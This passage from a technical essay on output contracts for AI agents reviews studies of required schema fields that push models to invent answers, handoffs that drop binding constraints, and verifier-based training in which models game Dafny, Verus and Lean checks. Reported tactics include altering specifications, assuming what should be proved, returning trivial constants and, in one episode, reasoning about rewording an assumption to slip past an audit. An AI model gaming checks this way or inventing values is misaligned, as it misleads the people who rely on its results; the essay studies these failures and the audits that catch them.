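Two versions of this gate eliminated actions on the wrong record, but agents completed only 26% to 32% of tasks with them, compared with 74% to 75% under the methods that required agents to act. The results imply that only 5 of the 60 tasks were truly ambiguous. Yet the less strict version blocked action in 205 of 300 runs, including 180 in which the agent could have worked out the target from the available information. A useful gate would need better evidence for its scores, such as who is working on the project.

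### Constraints that lose their force

A handoff can mention a constraint without making clear that it is binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a reviewer finds that a summary for an outside company lacks security approval. The handoff describes the approval as a formality that can come later, and the next agent sends the summary. A schema with a text field for "open issues" would accept this handoff.

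Sun and colleagues studied 1,296 such cases with six model configurations. The reviewer had correctly identified the obstacle in every case. When the handoff left the problem for someone else to resolve, the obstacle was no longer treated as binding in 76.7% of cases, and the next agent chose a forbidden action in 60.8%. Even when a shortened handoff kept its schema, the obstacle was no longer treated as binding in 27.8% of cases, though no forbidden action followed.

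Sun and colleagues tested a repair that states the obstacle in four fields: that work must stop, what is missing, who can resolve it, and what the agent may do meanwhile. They added these fields to 64 handoffs, most of which had lost the constraint, and ran each handoff twice. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. It was 7.0% when they left out the field for stopping work, but stayed at zero when they left out any one of the others. These rates depend partly on the set-up, because the next agent was instructed not to treat mere caveats as a reason to stop.

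Making the four fields compulsory would not be enough, since a model could fill them with "none". In the experiment, their content came from the original record of the obstacle. A harness can do the same by copying the reviewer's finding into every later handoff, so that no model can rephrase it. An approval rule in a monitor, like ContrAgent's for refunds, would also apply regardless of what the handoff contains.

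### Claims without support

An empty search result often leads to an unsupported claim. *SilentProbe* (2026) examined 94 runs in which an agent's last query to a commercial database returned no rows. Most of the replies were cautious, but 41% wrongly told the user that nothing existed, and 12% contained an invented figure, such as "5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies."

Code could catch the invented figure by requiring every number in the answer to appear in a tool's result or to follow from such results by a recorded calculation. That check would not catch the false claim of absence, because the query did return nothing. To catch that error, code would need the list of search terms the database accepts, so that it could tell an unknown term from a search that found no match. The models didn't have that list either. In 11 of the 94 runs the agent tried other terms, but none worked.

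A contract can also require the location of the evidence for each value, but current models often can't supply it. When Zhang and colleagues counted a value as right only if the agent had also located its source correctly, the score fell from 93.1% to 60.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 96.3% to 72.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Part of the fall may reflect a different mix of documents, because only 81 of the 100 have reference locations. Agents tended to cite labels that appear literally in the text and to omit the sources of values they had calculated. A contract that required correct evidence for every value would therefore reject many correct values.

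### Semantic errors that a schema does prevent

Enforcing a schema can improve content as well as form. In OrderBench, it reduced unsafe acceptances from 40 to 25 of 300 orders with Llama and from 135 to 125 with Gemma, and both differences were statistically significant. Qwen3 showed no clear change, and GPT-OSS had only one unsafe acceptance without enforcement. The benefit over a prompt followed by a validator may be smaller than these figures suggest, because nearly a third of Llama's replies without enforcement did not fit the schema, and a validator would have stopped any unsafe orders among them.

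The effect is clearest when a model gives the right answer in the wrong type. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five models with up to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Two of the models wrote the prices on a receipt as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required numbers. Constrained decoding made them write numbers, and the score for correct content on that task rose from 0% to 100%.

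Another of Chavan's tasks required a web search followed by an email. The smallest model called only the search tool, with or without constrained decoding, because the schema required at least one call. A minimum of two would have excluded that reply, but the developer would have had to know beforehand that the request needed two actions. A slightly larger model made both calls under constrained decoding, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The automatic scorer still gave it full marks because it tested only whether the required fields were present.

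## Can a required field make a model invent an answer?

Suppose step A of the refund workflow must also report why the customer is returning the item, and the schema allows "damaged", "wrong size" and "changed mind". The customer wrote only "I'm sending item 2 back." The message gives no reason, but the field is required, so the model can satisfy the schema only by inventing one. If the shop pays return postage only for damaged items, an invented "changed mind" may cost the customer money.

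Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, measured how often models make up values in this situation.

### Reactions to a post without replies

Usman asked thirteen models questions that the input could not answer. In the main test, a social media post came with engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply, and the model had to describe how people had reacted. The post and the question stayed the same, and only the answer format varied:

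- **Prose:** two to four sentences.
- **Schema with escape values:** every field had a value that the model could truthfully give when there was no answer. This was "insufficient_evidence" in closed lists, and null elsewhere.
- **Schema with required fields only:** the model had to choose a sentiment from a closed list, name a minimum number of themes and give a representative quote.

Any concrete claim about the replies had to be invented, so code could score the JSON answers without a judge. A language model judged the prose answers, and a second judge from another model family agreed with it 93% of the time. The table shows the share of answers with invented content.

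| Model | Prose | Escape values | Required fields only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
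| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98% | 100% | 100% |

The effect was clearest in GPT-5.5, which invented a reaction in one of 40 prose answers, in none with escape values, and in all 40 with required fields only. Even with so few trials, the 95% confidence intervals are far apart: 0–13% for prose and 91–100% for required fields. The schema was only in the prompt, so the model could still have declined in prose.

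The results for the other models give weaker support to Usman's conclusion that the form itself causes the invention. Ten of the thirteen models invented content in 100% of trials with required fields, but seven of the nine open models had already done so in at least 88% of their prose answers, so there was little room for an increase. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the opposite effect. It refused to fill in the form in all 40 trials with required fields, but when escape values were available, it filled in the form and invented content in 58% of trials.

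### Closed lists and free text

In a second test, Usman gave GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models 20 support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. The schema required the customer's sentiment, the main complaints and a verbatim quote. GPT-5.5 invented the sentiment in all 20 trials. For example, it reported a "frustrated" customer from a ticket that recorded only a high priority and three earlier contacts. It invented complaints in 3 trials but never invented a quote, writing "no quote available" in the text field instead. A free-text field allows such a disclaimer, but a closed list accepts only the values it contains.

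A disclaimer in a text field helps a human reader more than a program. A dashboard that displays customer quotes would print "no quote available" as if the customer had said it, and code can't recognize every way of saying that nothing is known. If the field's allowed values are a closed list that includes "insufficient_evidence", the next step can test for that exact value.

The Claude models invented nothing about the tickets in any format, although Sonnet had invented a crowd's mood in 90% of trials with the same kind of schema. When the transcript was present, all four models filled in every required field correctly, so the refusals depended on the missing evidence. Usman suggests that safety training may make models stricter about words attributed to one person than about a summary of a crowd. But requiring a verbatim quote also makes the missing evidence obvious, and two domains are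 too few to separate these explanations. A developer should therefore test a model on the actual form it will fill in.

### An instruction not to guess

Usman also told six models not to infer sentiment and to say when there was no reaction data. In an earlier version of the task, this instruction had cut invention in prose from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it made no difference for four of the six models, including GPT-5.5. Phi-4's invention rate fell from 100% to 0%, but only because it returned null in every field, which a decoder enforcing that schema would have prevented. Opus resisted inventing answers with or without the instruction.

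This test had only ten trials per model, so a model that invented an answer in all ten could still have a true rate as low as about 72%. The results are enough reason to distrust the instruction as a safeguard, but not enough to compare the models.

OpenAI found a similar conflict between format and honesty in an earlier model, GPT-5.2. For the model's system card, OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts and counted how often the model answered anyway. GPT-5.2 Thinking answered 88.8% of the questions with strict output requirements, such as "Only output an integer", and 54% of those with lenient ones. The previous model, GPT-5.1, answered about 34% of both. OpenAI attributes the result to GPT-5.2 prioritizing strict instructions over abstaining. The format explains only part of the increase, since GPT-5.2 also answered more often than GPT-5.1 under lenient requirements.

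### The cost of a refusal

Haiku's refusals were honest, but they broke the format in all 40 trials, and Opus's broke it in 39 of 53. A program that expects JSON can't distinguish a careful refusal written in prose from a malfunction. Usman calls this problem the "refusal tax".

A harness that validates and retries could make the outcome worse, because it would respond to the refusal with an error message and prompt the model again. Usman didn't test this, but *Padding to k* (Barali and Paudel, 2026) tested a close equivalent with lists. Models were asked to extract items from 558 real documents under a schema that set a minimum number of entries, often more than the document contained. One email contained a single request, but the schema required at least three. Qwen3.5-9B listed that request, plus a sentence that requested nothing and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan".

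When a model returned fewer entries than the minimum, Barali and Paudel sent back only the validation error and let it retry. For Qwen3.5-9B, 10.0% of these replies had more entries than the document had true items before the retry, and 69.0% did after it. For Kimi K3, a larger open model, the share rose from 14.0% to 78.3%. Checking whether each entry occurs in the source would not fix this, because about half of all the surplus entries produced under a minimum in the prompt passed such a check.

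On the support tickets, Opus returned a JSON object of its own design, with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason, instead of inventing values or writing prose. Usman calls this a structured refusal. It still breaks the required schema, but a program can read it and act on it.

Under constrained decoding, a model can't improvise such an object, so the developer has to include it in the schema as an alternative to the answer:

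```
result    either   status   "answered"
                   reason   "damaged", "wrong size" or "changed mind"

          or       status   "insufficient_data"
                   missing  text
```

According to OpenAI's guide, the top level of a schema can't be a choice between two objects, so the choice here is inside a field called "result". OpenAI and Anthropic also build refusal signals into their replies, but these report refusals on safety grounds, so they can't replace this choice.

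### Do models use an escape value?

In PhantomFill, GPT-5.5 used the escape values in every trial, Opus in 91% of trials, and Sonnet in only 10%. Eight of the nine open models still invented content in at least 92% of trials. The ninth, Gemma 4 26B, avoided inventing content in 40%.

Usman then tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters under constrained decoding that allowed the escape values. The models never returned an escape value for the sentiment, themes or representative reaction, the three fields that determined whether a reply counted as invented. They did return "insufficient_evidence" 12 times for the level of controversy. Usman counts 203 trials, although five models with 40 trials each make 200.

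Usman interprets this pattern as the models avoiding the escape value whenever choosing it would mean not giving an answer. A simpler explanation is that they rarely recognized that the evidence was missing, since all five had invented reactions in 82% to 100% of their prose answers. Constrained decoding allows a model to output an escape value, but doesn't ensure that the model assigns it a high probability.

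Other experiments show that open models can use an escape value such as "N/A". Barali and Paudel tested eight open models on documents that contained none of the requested items. When the decoder enforced a minimum of one entry, the models listed something in 82.4% of replies. Allowing "N/A" lowered this to 30.0%, slightly below the 34.9% measured without a minimum. It helped less when the minimum was three or five and the document contained fewer items than that, sometimes none. In those cases, the share of padded lists fell from 90.1% to 51.0%, and the two smallest models still padded over 80% of theirs.

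These models may have used the escape more than Usman's did because they were larger on the whole and because the prompt explicitly told them to write "N/A" if the information was not available. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) suggests that the prompt matters a great deal. Adding a line that specified what to reply when abstaining raised the abstention rate of open models from 20% to 91%. Sanaei and Rajabzadeh (2025), in *Depth and Autonomy*, found a similar effect when they asked a model to count the "evidence" in a seventh-century letter. The model reported about five to seven items on average when it had no way to abstain, but none in at least 49 of 50 runs when it had one.

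But a model may use an escape value without judging the evidence. The prompts in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* also stated how confident a model had to be before it should answer. Raising this threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models abstain more often, but with the added line, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points. It was already at 93%, so it had little room to rise, but it did not rise without the line either.

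The newest closed models in these results are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The problem persists in recent open models. Barali and Paudel also tested models on hosted services, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and all of them produced longer lists when the prompt contained a minimum that the document couldn't meet.

### Shortcut or compliance?

When the evidence is missing and the schema has no escape value, no reply can be both accepted and true, so A and I in the contract table have no output in common. A model that fills in the form is doing what the schema requires, and the contract is at fault. Barali and Paudel accept that padding is partly instruction-following. They still count it as a failure, because developers write a schema before they see the document, and because a rule that gave priority to the minimum would have to accept any filler.

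An escape value, such as "unknown", lets the model give a reply that is both accepted and true when evidence is missing. If the model still invents a value, that is an error if it didn't recognize that the evidence was missing, and a shortcut if it did.

GPT-5.5 could evidently tell that the answer was missing, since it declined to answer in prose and used the escape values every time. Its 100% rate of invented answers with required fields therefore looks like compliance. Qwen3.5-9B behaved similarly when Barali and Paudel let it reason first, mentioning the shortage of items in 88% to 89% of the cases in which it then padded the list. The small open models in PhantomFill and Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented reactions in nearly all formats, which looks more like error. None of these results clearly shows a shortcut.

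Compliance is a much easier problem for developers to fix. GPT-5.5 needed only an escape value in each field, while a model that doesn't notice missing evidence has to be checked externally or replaced.

### A truthful value for "not known"

Every required field in a handoff therefore needs a value that truthfully means "not known", and the next step needs a defined response to it. For the refund workflow, the contract might specify:

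| Field | Value for "not known" | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the return | "not_stated" in the closed list | Ask the customer before deciding who pays the postage |
| Returned items | An empty list | Skip step B and ask which items came back |
| Refund amount | null | Block the payment and pass the case to the refunds team |

The second column alone isn't enough. Step B's precondition rejects an empty list, so without a separate route the harness would treat a correct empty list from step A as a failure and might request the list again. The amount should be null, not 0, because a later step could add 0 to a total without flagging that the real amount is unknown.

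The field should still be required. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for data extraction, distinguishes a field that is explicitly null from one that is absent. A null indicates that there is no value, whereas an absent field may only mean that the model skipped it. If the field is required but allows null, the validator catches the omission.

Anthropic allows at most 16 fields per request that accept more than one type, such as a number or null, so a large form may not be able to allow null in every field. It also advises developers to simplify complex schemas by making optional fields required and having Claude supply a default value where a reasonable one exists. For a fact about a customer, a default would be another invented value. Adding "not_stated" to a field's list of allowed values avoids the limit, because the field still has only one type.

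Usman recommends an automatic check that flags every required closed list without an escape value. The check takes little effort and is worth running, but it would have missed some cases of 100% invention in the study, contrary to Usman's claim that it would have caught them all. Six open models reached 100% even with escape values available. Lists with a minimum length need the same attention, because a document without any matching items can't satisfy them. They are fairly common. Barali and Paudel report that 7.7% of 9,542 real schemas require at least one entry in a list of texts or objects.

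An escape value such as "not_stated" can also become the easiest output to get accepted, because the model can return it without reading anything. The harness can limit this by accepting the value only if the record of calls shows that step A opened the customer's message, though it can't check that the model read the message properly. Allowing an escape can also lead models to leave out true items. When Barali and Paudel added a line to a schema's minimum saying that a shorter list was fine, models padded their lists less than they did with no minimum, but they missed 24.3% of the true items, compared with 17.0% with no minimum. A developer should therefore test each form on inputs that lack the answer and on inputs that contain it, and count both the invented values and the unnecessary escapes.

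## How can an agent satisfy a formal specification without doing the intended work?

When a step outputs a program, its contract can be written alongside the code in a verification language such as Dafny. An automatic verifier then tries to prove that the code satisfies the postconditions for every input the preconditions allow, rather than testing results one at a time. This automates Hoare logic and is the strongest form a contract can take. An agent can still get a program past the verifier without doing the intended work.

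In Dafny, the refund calculation from the running example looks like this:

```
method Refund(n: int) returns (amount: int)
  requires 1 <= n <= 3
  ensures  0 < amount <= 120
{
  amount := 40 * n;
}
```

The "requires" line is the precondition, the "ensures" line is the postcondition, and n is the number of returned items. The verifier turns the method into proof obligations, statements that must all be true if the code is correct, and passes them to a solver that looks for a proof. Here that proof is the one worked out earlier with Hoare's assignment axiom. If the body multiplied by 50, three items would give 150, and the verifier would reject the method without anyone having to think of testing that case.

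Longer programs also need proof annotations, which help the verifier but don't change what the program does. The example that Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, use is a method that searches a list and returns the position i of the first match, or the list's length if there is no match. For a list of items on an order, its postconditions would be:

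```
ensures 0 <= i <= items.Length
ensures i < items.Length ==> items[i] == wanted
ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> items[k] != wanted
```

The second line requires any returned position inside the list to hold the wanted item, and the third requires that no earlier position holds it. A loop that checks the items in order is correct, but Dafny accepts it only with loop invariants, mainly that none of the items checked so far is the wanted one. Ma and colleagues note that most models are much worse at writing such annotations than at writing code.

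### Three routes around the proof

An agent that can't finish a proof, or doesn't try to, has three other ways to make the verifier report success.

| Route | In the refund method | What the verifier has established |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the question | The agent removes the limit of 120, or adds a precondition that n must be 1 | The code satisfies a different contract |
| Assuming what should be proved | The agent tells the verifier to accept the postcondition without proof | Nothing about the amount |
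| Proving a weak specification | The method always returns 120 | The code satisfies the contract exactly as its author wrote it |

The second route exists because verification languages need a way to state facts without proving them. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) explains that these statements are meant for facts about hardware, libraries and the environment, which lie outside the verified code. If an agent uses one to assume the property it was supposed to prove, the verifier still reports zero errors.

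Both of these routes leave a trace, because the agent has to alter the contract or add an assumption, but the third does not. A method that returns 120 for every n has a valid proof, and only someone who knows that the customer should get 40 euros per item can see the problem.

A specification can look thorough and still allow this. Without the third line of the search contract, a method could always return the list's length, which means "not found", and still satisfy the first two lines. The second line would hold because it applies only to positions inside the list.

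*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a master's thesis of May 2026, defines "hack rate" as the share of verified programs that altered the specification or used a forbidden construct. This definition excludes the method that always returns 120 and the shortcuts the thesis later found.

### Specification hacking in a training run

The thesis trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, using rewards based on Dafny's verifier. The tasks were programming exercises translated into Dafny, 618 for training and 265 for validation. For each, the model received an English description, a formal specification and an empty method to fill in. A program earned a reward of 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. From the beginning, an automatic check designed to block the first two routes gave no reward to programs that changed the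 preconditions or postconditions, or that used known ways of bypassing the proof.

The average validation reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581 in 430 training steps. Since compiling alone earns 0.1, this implies that between 53% and 58% of the programs verified. But the model seems to have learned something simpler than programming. In the training logs, which recorded its answers to five validation exercises at each checkpoint, the answers that verified were mostly very short, often a single call to an existing function. The model also settled early on an answer to each exercise that hardly changed afterwards.

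Short, stable answers could be good ones, so the next step was to read them. In an exercise called Cowbell Packing, the postcondition required only that the result not be negative, and the model returned 0, which passes verification for every input but does not solve the problem. In another exercise, about the remaining area of a farm, the specification included a helper function with the complete formula, ab − a − b + 1. The model called the helper and returned its result.

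The thesis counts both as specification hacking, but the Cowbell program would give users wrong answers, while the farm program would give them the right area. Calling the helper is a shortcut only because the exercise was supposed to teach the model to write the calculation itself. The refund method has the same difficulty, because the postcondition "amount == 40 * n" would exclude the constant 120 but also give the model the code. The search contract avoids this by describing the right position without giving a procedure for finding it.

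In both exercises the verifier worked correctly, and the thesis attributes the fault to the specifications. Five exercises are too few to estimate how much of the rise in reward came from such cases. The logs also showed a weaker effect from the reward for compiling, as the model converged on standard templates that compiled even when they didn't verify.

As a remedy, the thesis cleaned the data, using Claude Opus 4.5 to rate each task in a larger benchmark on how faithful its specification was to the English description, how much of the solution the specification revealed, and how difficult the task was. Of 2,334 tasks, 1,149 passed the filter, including only 196 of the 677 from the same source as the original exercises. When the training was repeated on the filtered tasks, the validation reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097.

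The lower reward doesn't measure how much hacking occurred earlier, because the filter had also removed the easiest tasks, and the new run used additional sources and a different answer format. A model's ratings can also miss weak specifications, and the filter was designed to allow some leakage. Later, a larger model could make up to four attempts and received the verifier's error messages after each failure. The share of filtered validation tasks it verified rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. The thesis's abstract gives the starting point as 9.7%, but that is the smaller model's final average reward.

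### When the model writes the specification

The weak specifications in the thesis were already in the data, but a model that writes its own specifications can also produce weak ones. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to add contracts to existing Dafny code. At first, the reward depended only on whether the result compiled and verified.

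With this reward, the models learned to leave out clauses that the verifier might reject and to write trivial ones. For the refund code, "amount > 0" would verify as readily as "amount == 40 * n", although it barely constrains the refund. In a comparison using a 3-billion-parameter model, the share of specifications that verified rose during training, while the share at least as strong as a reference specification kept falling.

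Yan and colleagues then added a reward for matching or exceeding the strength of the reference. With P for preconditions and Q for postconditions, the verifier has to prove

P(ref) ⇒ P(new)  and  P(ref) ⇒ (Q(new) ⇒ Q(ref))

This turns Meyer's rule for subcontractors into a reward. The new contract may not require more than the reference or guarantee less. For the refund, "amount > 0" guarantees less than the reference because it doesn't imply "amount == 40 * n". The additional reward stopped the decline in quality and slightly reduced the share of specifications that passed verification.

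The method needs a reference, and here Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the references automatically. A new specification could therefore be stronger than its reference and still be too weak. In an agent's workflow, the step that does the work shouldn't also write the contract used to accept it, unless something independent checks the contract. Protecting a contract from changes doesn't help if the agent chose a weak one to begin with.

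### A frozen specification and an audit

Ma and colleagues don't let the model control the specification. Their training environment stores the original specification before an episode begins. The model then writes code and proof annotations, runs the verifier, reads the errors and revises, for up to 20 turns. Each submission also goes through a two-part integrity audit.

1. The specification check extracts the contract from the submitted program and compares it with the stored one. New formatting or comments make no difference, but a missing, weaker, stronger or additional clause fails.
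2. The proof check looks for constructs that make the verifier accept something without proof. It allows those that the task's author had already used and rejects any that the model added.

The audit's result takes priority over the verifier's. A submission's score is

s = Ω − 1 × [audit failed] − 3 × [proof check failed] + 2 × [verified, proof intact]

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, and the audit withholds the last bonus if the specification has changed. Ω is a weighted share of the proof obligations that the submission satisfies. Suppose a task has three postconditions with a category weight of 1, and two safety checks, such as staying within a list's bounds, with a category weight of 0.5. A program that fails one postcondition gets

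Ω = (1 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5 ≈ 0.78

The environment counts the obligations before the model starts, so the model can't improve its score by adding easy ones. The resulting scores make both kinds of cheating worse than an honest failure:

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| Complete proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
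| No submission | −1.5 |
| Proof that assumes what it should establish | −2 or lower |

After training with this score, a 35-billion-parameter model wrote verified code for 93.5% of the validation tasks from DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs, up from 66.1%. Training in the same environment with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure reached only 71.0%. Audit failures fell to almost zero on DafnyBench and to 0.4% of submissions on a second benchmark, which is based on changes to real Python projects. Ma and colleagues conclude that the model stopped using these routes once they were no longer rewarded.

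One episode shows why the penalty is so large. The task's contract was impossible to satisfy. The model worked this out and added an unchecked assumption, and the verifier then reported that every obligation was met. After the audit penalized the submission, the model considered in its written reasoning whether a differently worded assumption would pass the audit. That reasoning is much better evidence of deliberate evasion than a count of rejected proofs, though it comes from only one episode.

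The specification check is more secure than the proof check because it compares a submission with a known original and can detect any change to the contract's text. The proof check searches for constructs on a list of forbidden ones, so it can miss a construct that should be on the list but isn't. Its strength depends on how well the people who wrote the list know the verification language.

### Keeping the prover away from the gate

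Strelbytska and colleagues apply the same two checks to a different kind of proof. They translate specifications of distributed systems, such as databases and consensus protocols, into a form that Verus, a verifier for Rust code, can process. A model then tries to prove a property of the system. The first check rejects any change to what defines the problem, and the second rejects any new statement that Verus would accept without proof.

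They also protect the checks. A prover model writes the proof, a second model reviews it, and a set of ordinary programs called the gatekeeper controls what enters the final version. Each of the three has its own user account. The prover can't edit the record of verdicts or merge its own work, and the gatekeeper merges a proof only after it passes the automatic checks and the reviewer accepts it.

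In a separate evaluation of eleven models, the researchers examined failed attempts at tasks that a model never solved. On their own tasks, 0% to 1% of these attempts ended in a proof that verified only because the model had edited the task. On an older benchmark of short Rust functions, the share was 5%, and for GPT-5.6 Terra it was 27% of 66 failed attempts. Part of the difference is that models had more opportunity to edit the task on the older benchmark, where they returned the whole file. On the new tasks, they returned only the body of the proof, which the harness inserted into the original file.

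An agent may edit the task without trying to cheat. The author of a system may have relied on an unwritten condition, such as that messages eventually arrive, and a true property may be unprovable until someone adds it. An agent that adds the condition on its own fails the audit, just like one that assumes the conclusion. Strelbytska and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to decide which added assumptions are fair. Missing conditions didn't explain the failures in their evaluation, because at least two models had solved every new task without adding any assumptions.

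### Vero's three layers

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can write and verify whole repositories of connected files. Its 43 repositories, adapted from real software into the proof language Lean, contain 743 functions to implement and 2,705 specifications to prove. An agent has 90 minutes per repository, and a repository counts as solved only if the agent proves every specification.

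GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting solved 27 of the 43 repositories when it had to write both code and proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 8, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 at its default setting solved 2 each. The best agent proved 87.3% of the individual specifications, so most of its unsolved repositories were partly finished. These models are no longer the strongest available.

The grader has three layers of protection:

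1. It copies only the parts that the agent was allowed to write and inserts them into a fresh copy of the repository. Any change to a specification or a shared definition disappears.
2. It lists the axioms, or unproved starting points, on which each proof depends. It accepts the three standard axioms of Lean's logic and any that the benchmark's curators have approved for that repository.
3. It examines the agent's new definitions for ones that separate the meaning of a proof from the behaviour of the program. Fixed rules catch the clearest cases, and a language model judges others.

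The third layer is necessary because an agent can change what a specification means without editing its text. Suppose a specification requires a list's values to be in ascending order, and the agent supplies its own definition of "less than or equal" that holds for any two numbers. Every list then counts as sorted, even though the wording is unchanged and the proof uses no forbidden axiom.

While developing the benchmark, Ye and colleagues found a subtler case in a task about shortest paths. One submission defined the function to be proved as whatever answer the specification called for, which made every proof about it trivial. It then attached a separate, real path-finding algorithm as the code that would run. That code gave the same results as the reference program on 20,440 generated graphs, so tests would have found nothing wrong, but the proofs didn't apply to it. A stronger specification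 wouldn't have helped, because the function copied its answer from the specification. The grader now rejects any submission that substitutes code this way.

### The 368 rejected proofs

Most of the 368 results that the second layer rejected probably weren't attempts to cheat. Ye and colleagues suggest otherwise when they describe 14% of the specifications that the best agent left unproved as "rejected as cheating".

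The main cause was a Lean command that proves a statement about a finite set by running compiled code on every case. Lean normally checks each proof with its kernel, a small program that experts have examined closely. This command also relies on the much larger compiler, and Lean records this as an extra axiom. The axiom isn't on Vero's list, so the grader rejects the proof.

In the published example, GPT-5.5 had to show that converting each of an encoding's 58 characters to a number and back returns the original character. The statement is true, and the command is a legitimate part of Lean. In that repository, 28 of the agent's 53 specifications failed for this reason. Four repositories with large finite sets of cases account for 232 of the 368 rejections. This pattern is consistent with agents choosing a convenient tool for the type of problem.

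The rule is still reasonable, because a benchmark meant to accept only proofs checked by the kernel can't make exceptions, and a compiler error could let a false statement pass. But the number measures how often agents used a disallowed method, and counting deliberate evasions would require reading the individual proofs. A harness that reports "cheating" should therefore record which rule a submission broke, so that a developer can tell an unapproved proof method from a false definition.

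### The route that remains open

Together, these defences largely close the first two routes. Using a fresh copy of the specification, or comparing it with the original, stops the agent from changing it, and screening new definitions stops most changes to its meaning. Lists of forbidden constructs and permitted axioms stop unproved assumptions. Vero's list of permitted axioms is safer because it rejects anything unlisted, which a list of forbidden constructs would accept.

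None of these checks affects the third route. The Cowbell program, which always returns 0, would pass them all because its specification is unchanged, its proof is genuine, and the code that runs is the code the proof covers. A frozen specification preserves the mistake, and so does a signed list of requirements.

An honest agent can also satisfy a specification without doing the intended work. In five of Vero's runs, the agent replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler one that satisfied the same specifications. It proved all 250 of them, compared with 201 when it had to work with the original algorithm. Ye and colleagues consider these substitutions correct rather than shortcuts, and note that the agent gave up efficiency for an easier proof. Whether that is acceptable depends on the user. If the program has to answer thousands of requests a second, the specification is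 missing an essential requirement for speed.

A proof can also cover something other than the intended work. In one experiment, Ma and colleagues asked the agent to write a verified Python program that captured the behaviour needed to fix a software bug, and a patch to the real project. After training, the program passed verification in up to 88.1% of cases, but the patch passed the project's hidden tests in at most 72.5%. The verifier checked only the program, so the agent could still make a mistake when carrying the solution over to the project.

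A specification can even be so faulty that its most important property holds only because the system it describes can't do its job. Strelbytska and colleagues describe a public specification of a consensus protocol, which lets several computers agree on a leader. Its central safety property is that no two computers lead in the same term. The prover model first claimed that this property was false and gave a ten-step counterexample. The reviewer found that the first step was impossible under the specification, and the prover then proved the property. The proof worked because two contradictory conditions prevented any computer in a cluster of two or more from becoming a candidate, so no such cluster could ever have a leader.

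That proof would pass any audit for altered text or hidden assumptions. But the specification also required that some computer eventually become the leader, and this second property exposed the fault because it is false in any cluster of three or more computers.

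## How can one tell whether a contract is strong enough?

The fault in the consensus protocol was found only because its specification contained a second property. A weak contract usually goes unnoticed, because nothing fails when a check accepts a wrong result. To find the weakness, somebody has to look for an output that the contract accepts but its author would reject. How likely such outputs are depends partly on who wrote the contract.

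### The contract's author

A person who knows the shop can write down rules that a model couldn't guess, such as the deduction for a missing charger. But they have to think of the rules beforehand, and they can't write a contract for a step that an agent invents during the task.

A planning agent can write the contracts. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes such a system for questions about tables of data. An agent called the Architect divides each task into stages and writes a schema contract for each one. The contract lists the columns the stage needs, the columns it must add, keep or remove, and the allowed values. It also specifies whether the number of rows should stay the same, fall or rise, and can include postconditions in free text. Other agents then write the code, and a separate monitor applies fixed rules to each result without using a language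 model.

One task asked for the average of a geomagnetic index from three files of 8,760 hourly measurements each. The files had no header row, so the code read the first measurements as column names and joined the files incorrectly. The resulting table was 260 times too long, but its columns looked plausible and the code raised no error. The monitor caught the problem on a sample of 100 rows because one of its rules flags any table that grows more than fivefold. Khurana had set that rule in advance, so the case doesn't show that the Architect's own contract would have stopped the error. The Architect can require the number of rows to stay the same or allow any number.

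The main risk is that a single misreading of the task can affect both the plan and the contract. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system solved 44.8% of 105 multi-step scientific tasks and crashed on 7.6%. It apparently delivered a wrong answer on the other 47.6%, despite its contracts and monitor.

Letting an agent write the contract for its own work is riskier still, because training that rewards meeting the contract also rewards writing an easy one, as it did in Re:Form. Having a separate agent write the contract helps less if both agents run on the same model. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves that its harness never marks a step as done without a verdict from a check that the worker can't edit, but adds that this independence concerns only who may write what. If one model wrote both the work and the check, it can make the same mistake in both.

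### From a task description to a specification

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, measured how well models write contracts when the task is clear. They gave models 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, and asked them to write a precondition and a postcondition for each in Verus, without having to solve the problems.

A specification is sound if it accepts nothing that the task forbids, and complete if it accepts everything that the task allows. With A for the accepted outputs and I for the intended ones, a postcondition is sound if A ⊆ I and complete if I ⊆ A. To test both properties, each problem came with four groups of cases:

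| Test case | Required verdict | Average number per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Valid input | The precondition accepts it | 80 |
| Invalid input | The precondition rejects it | 21 |
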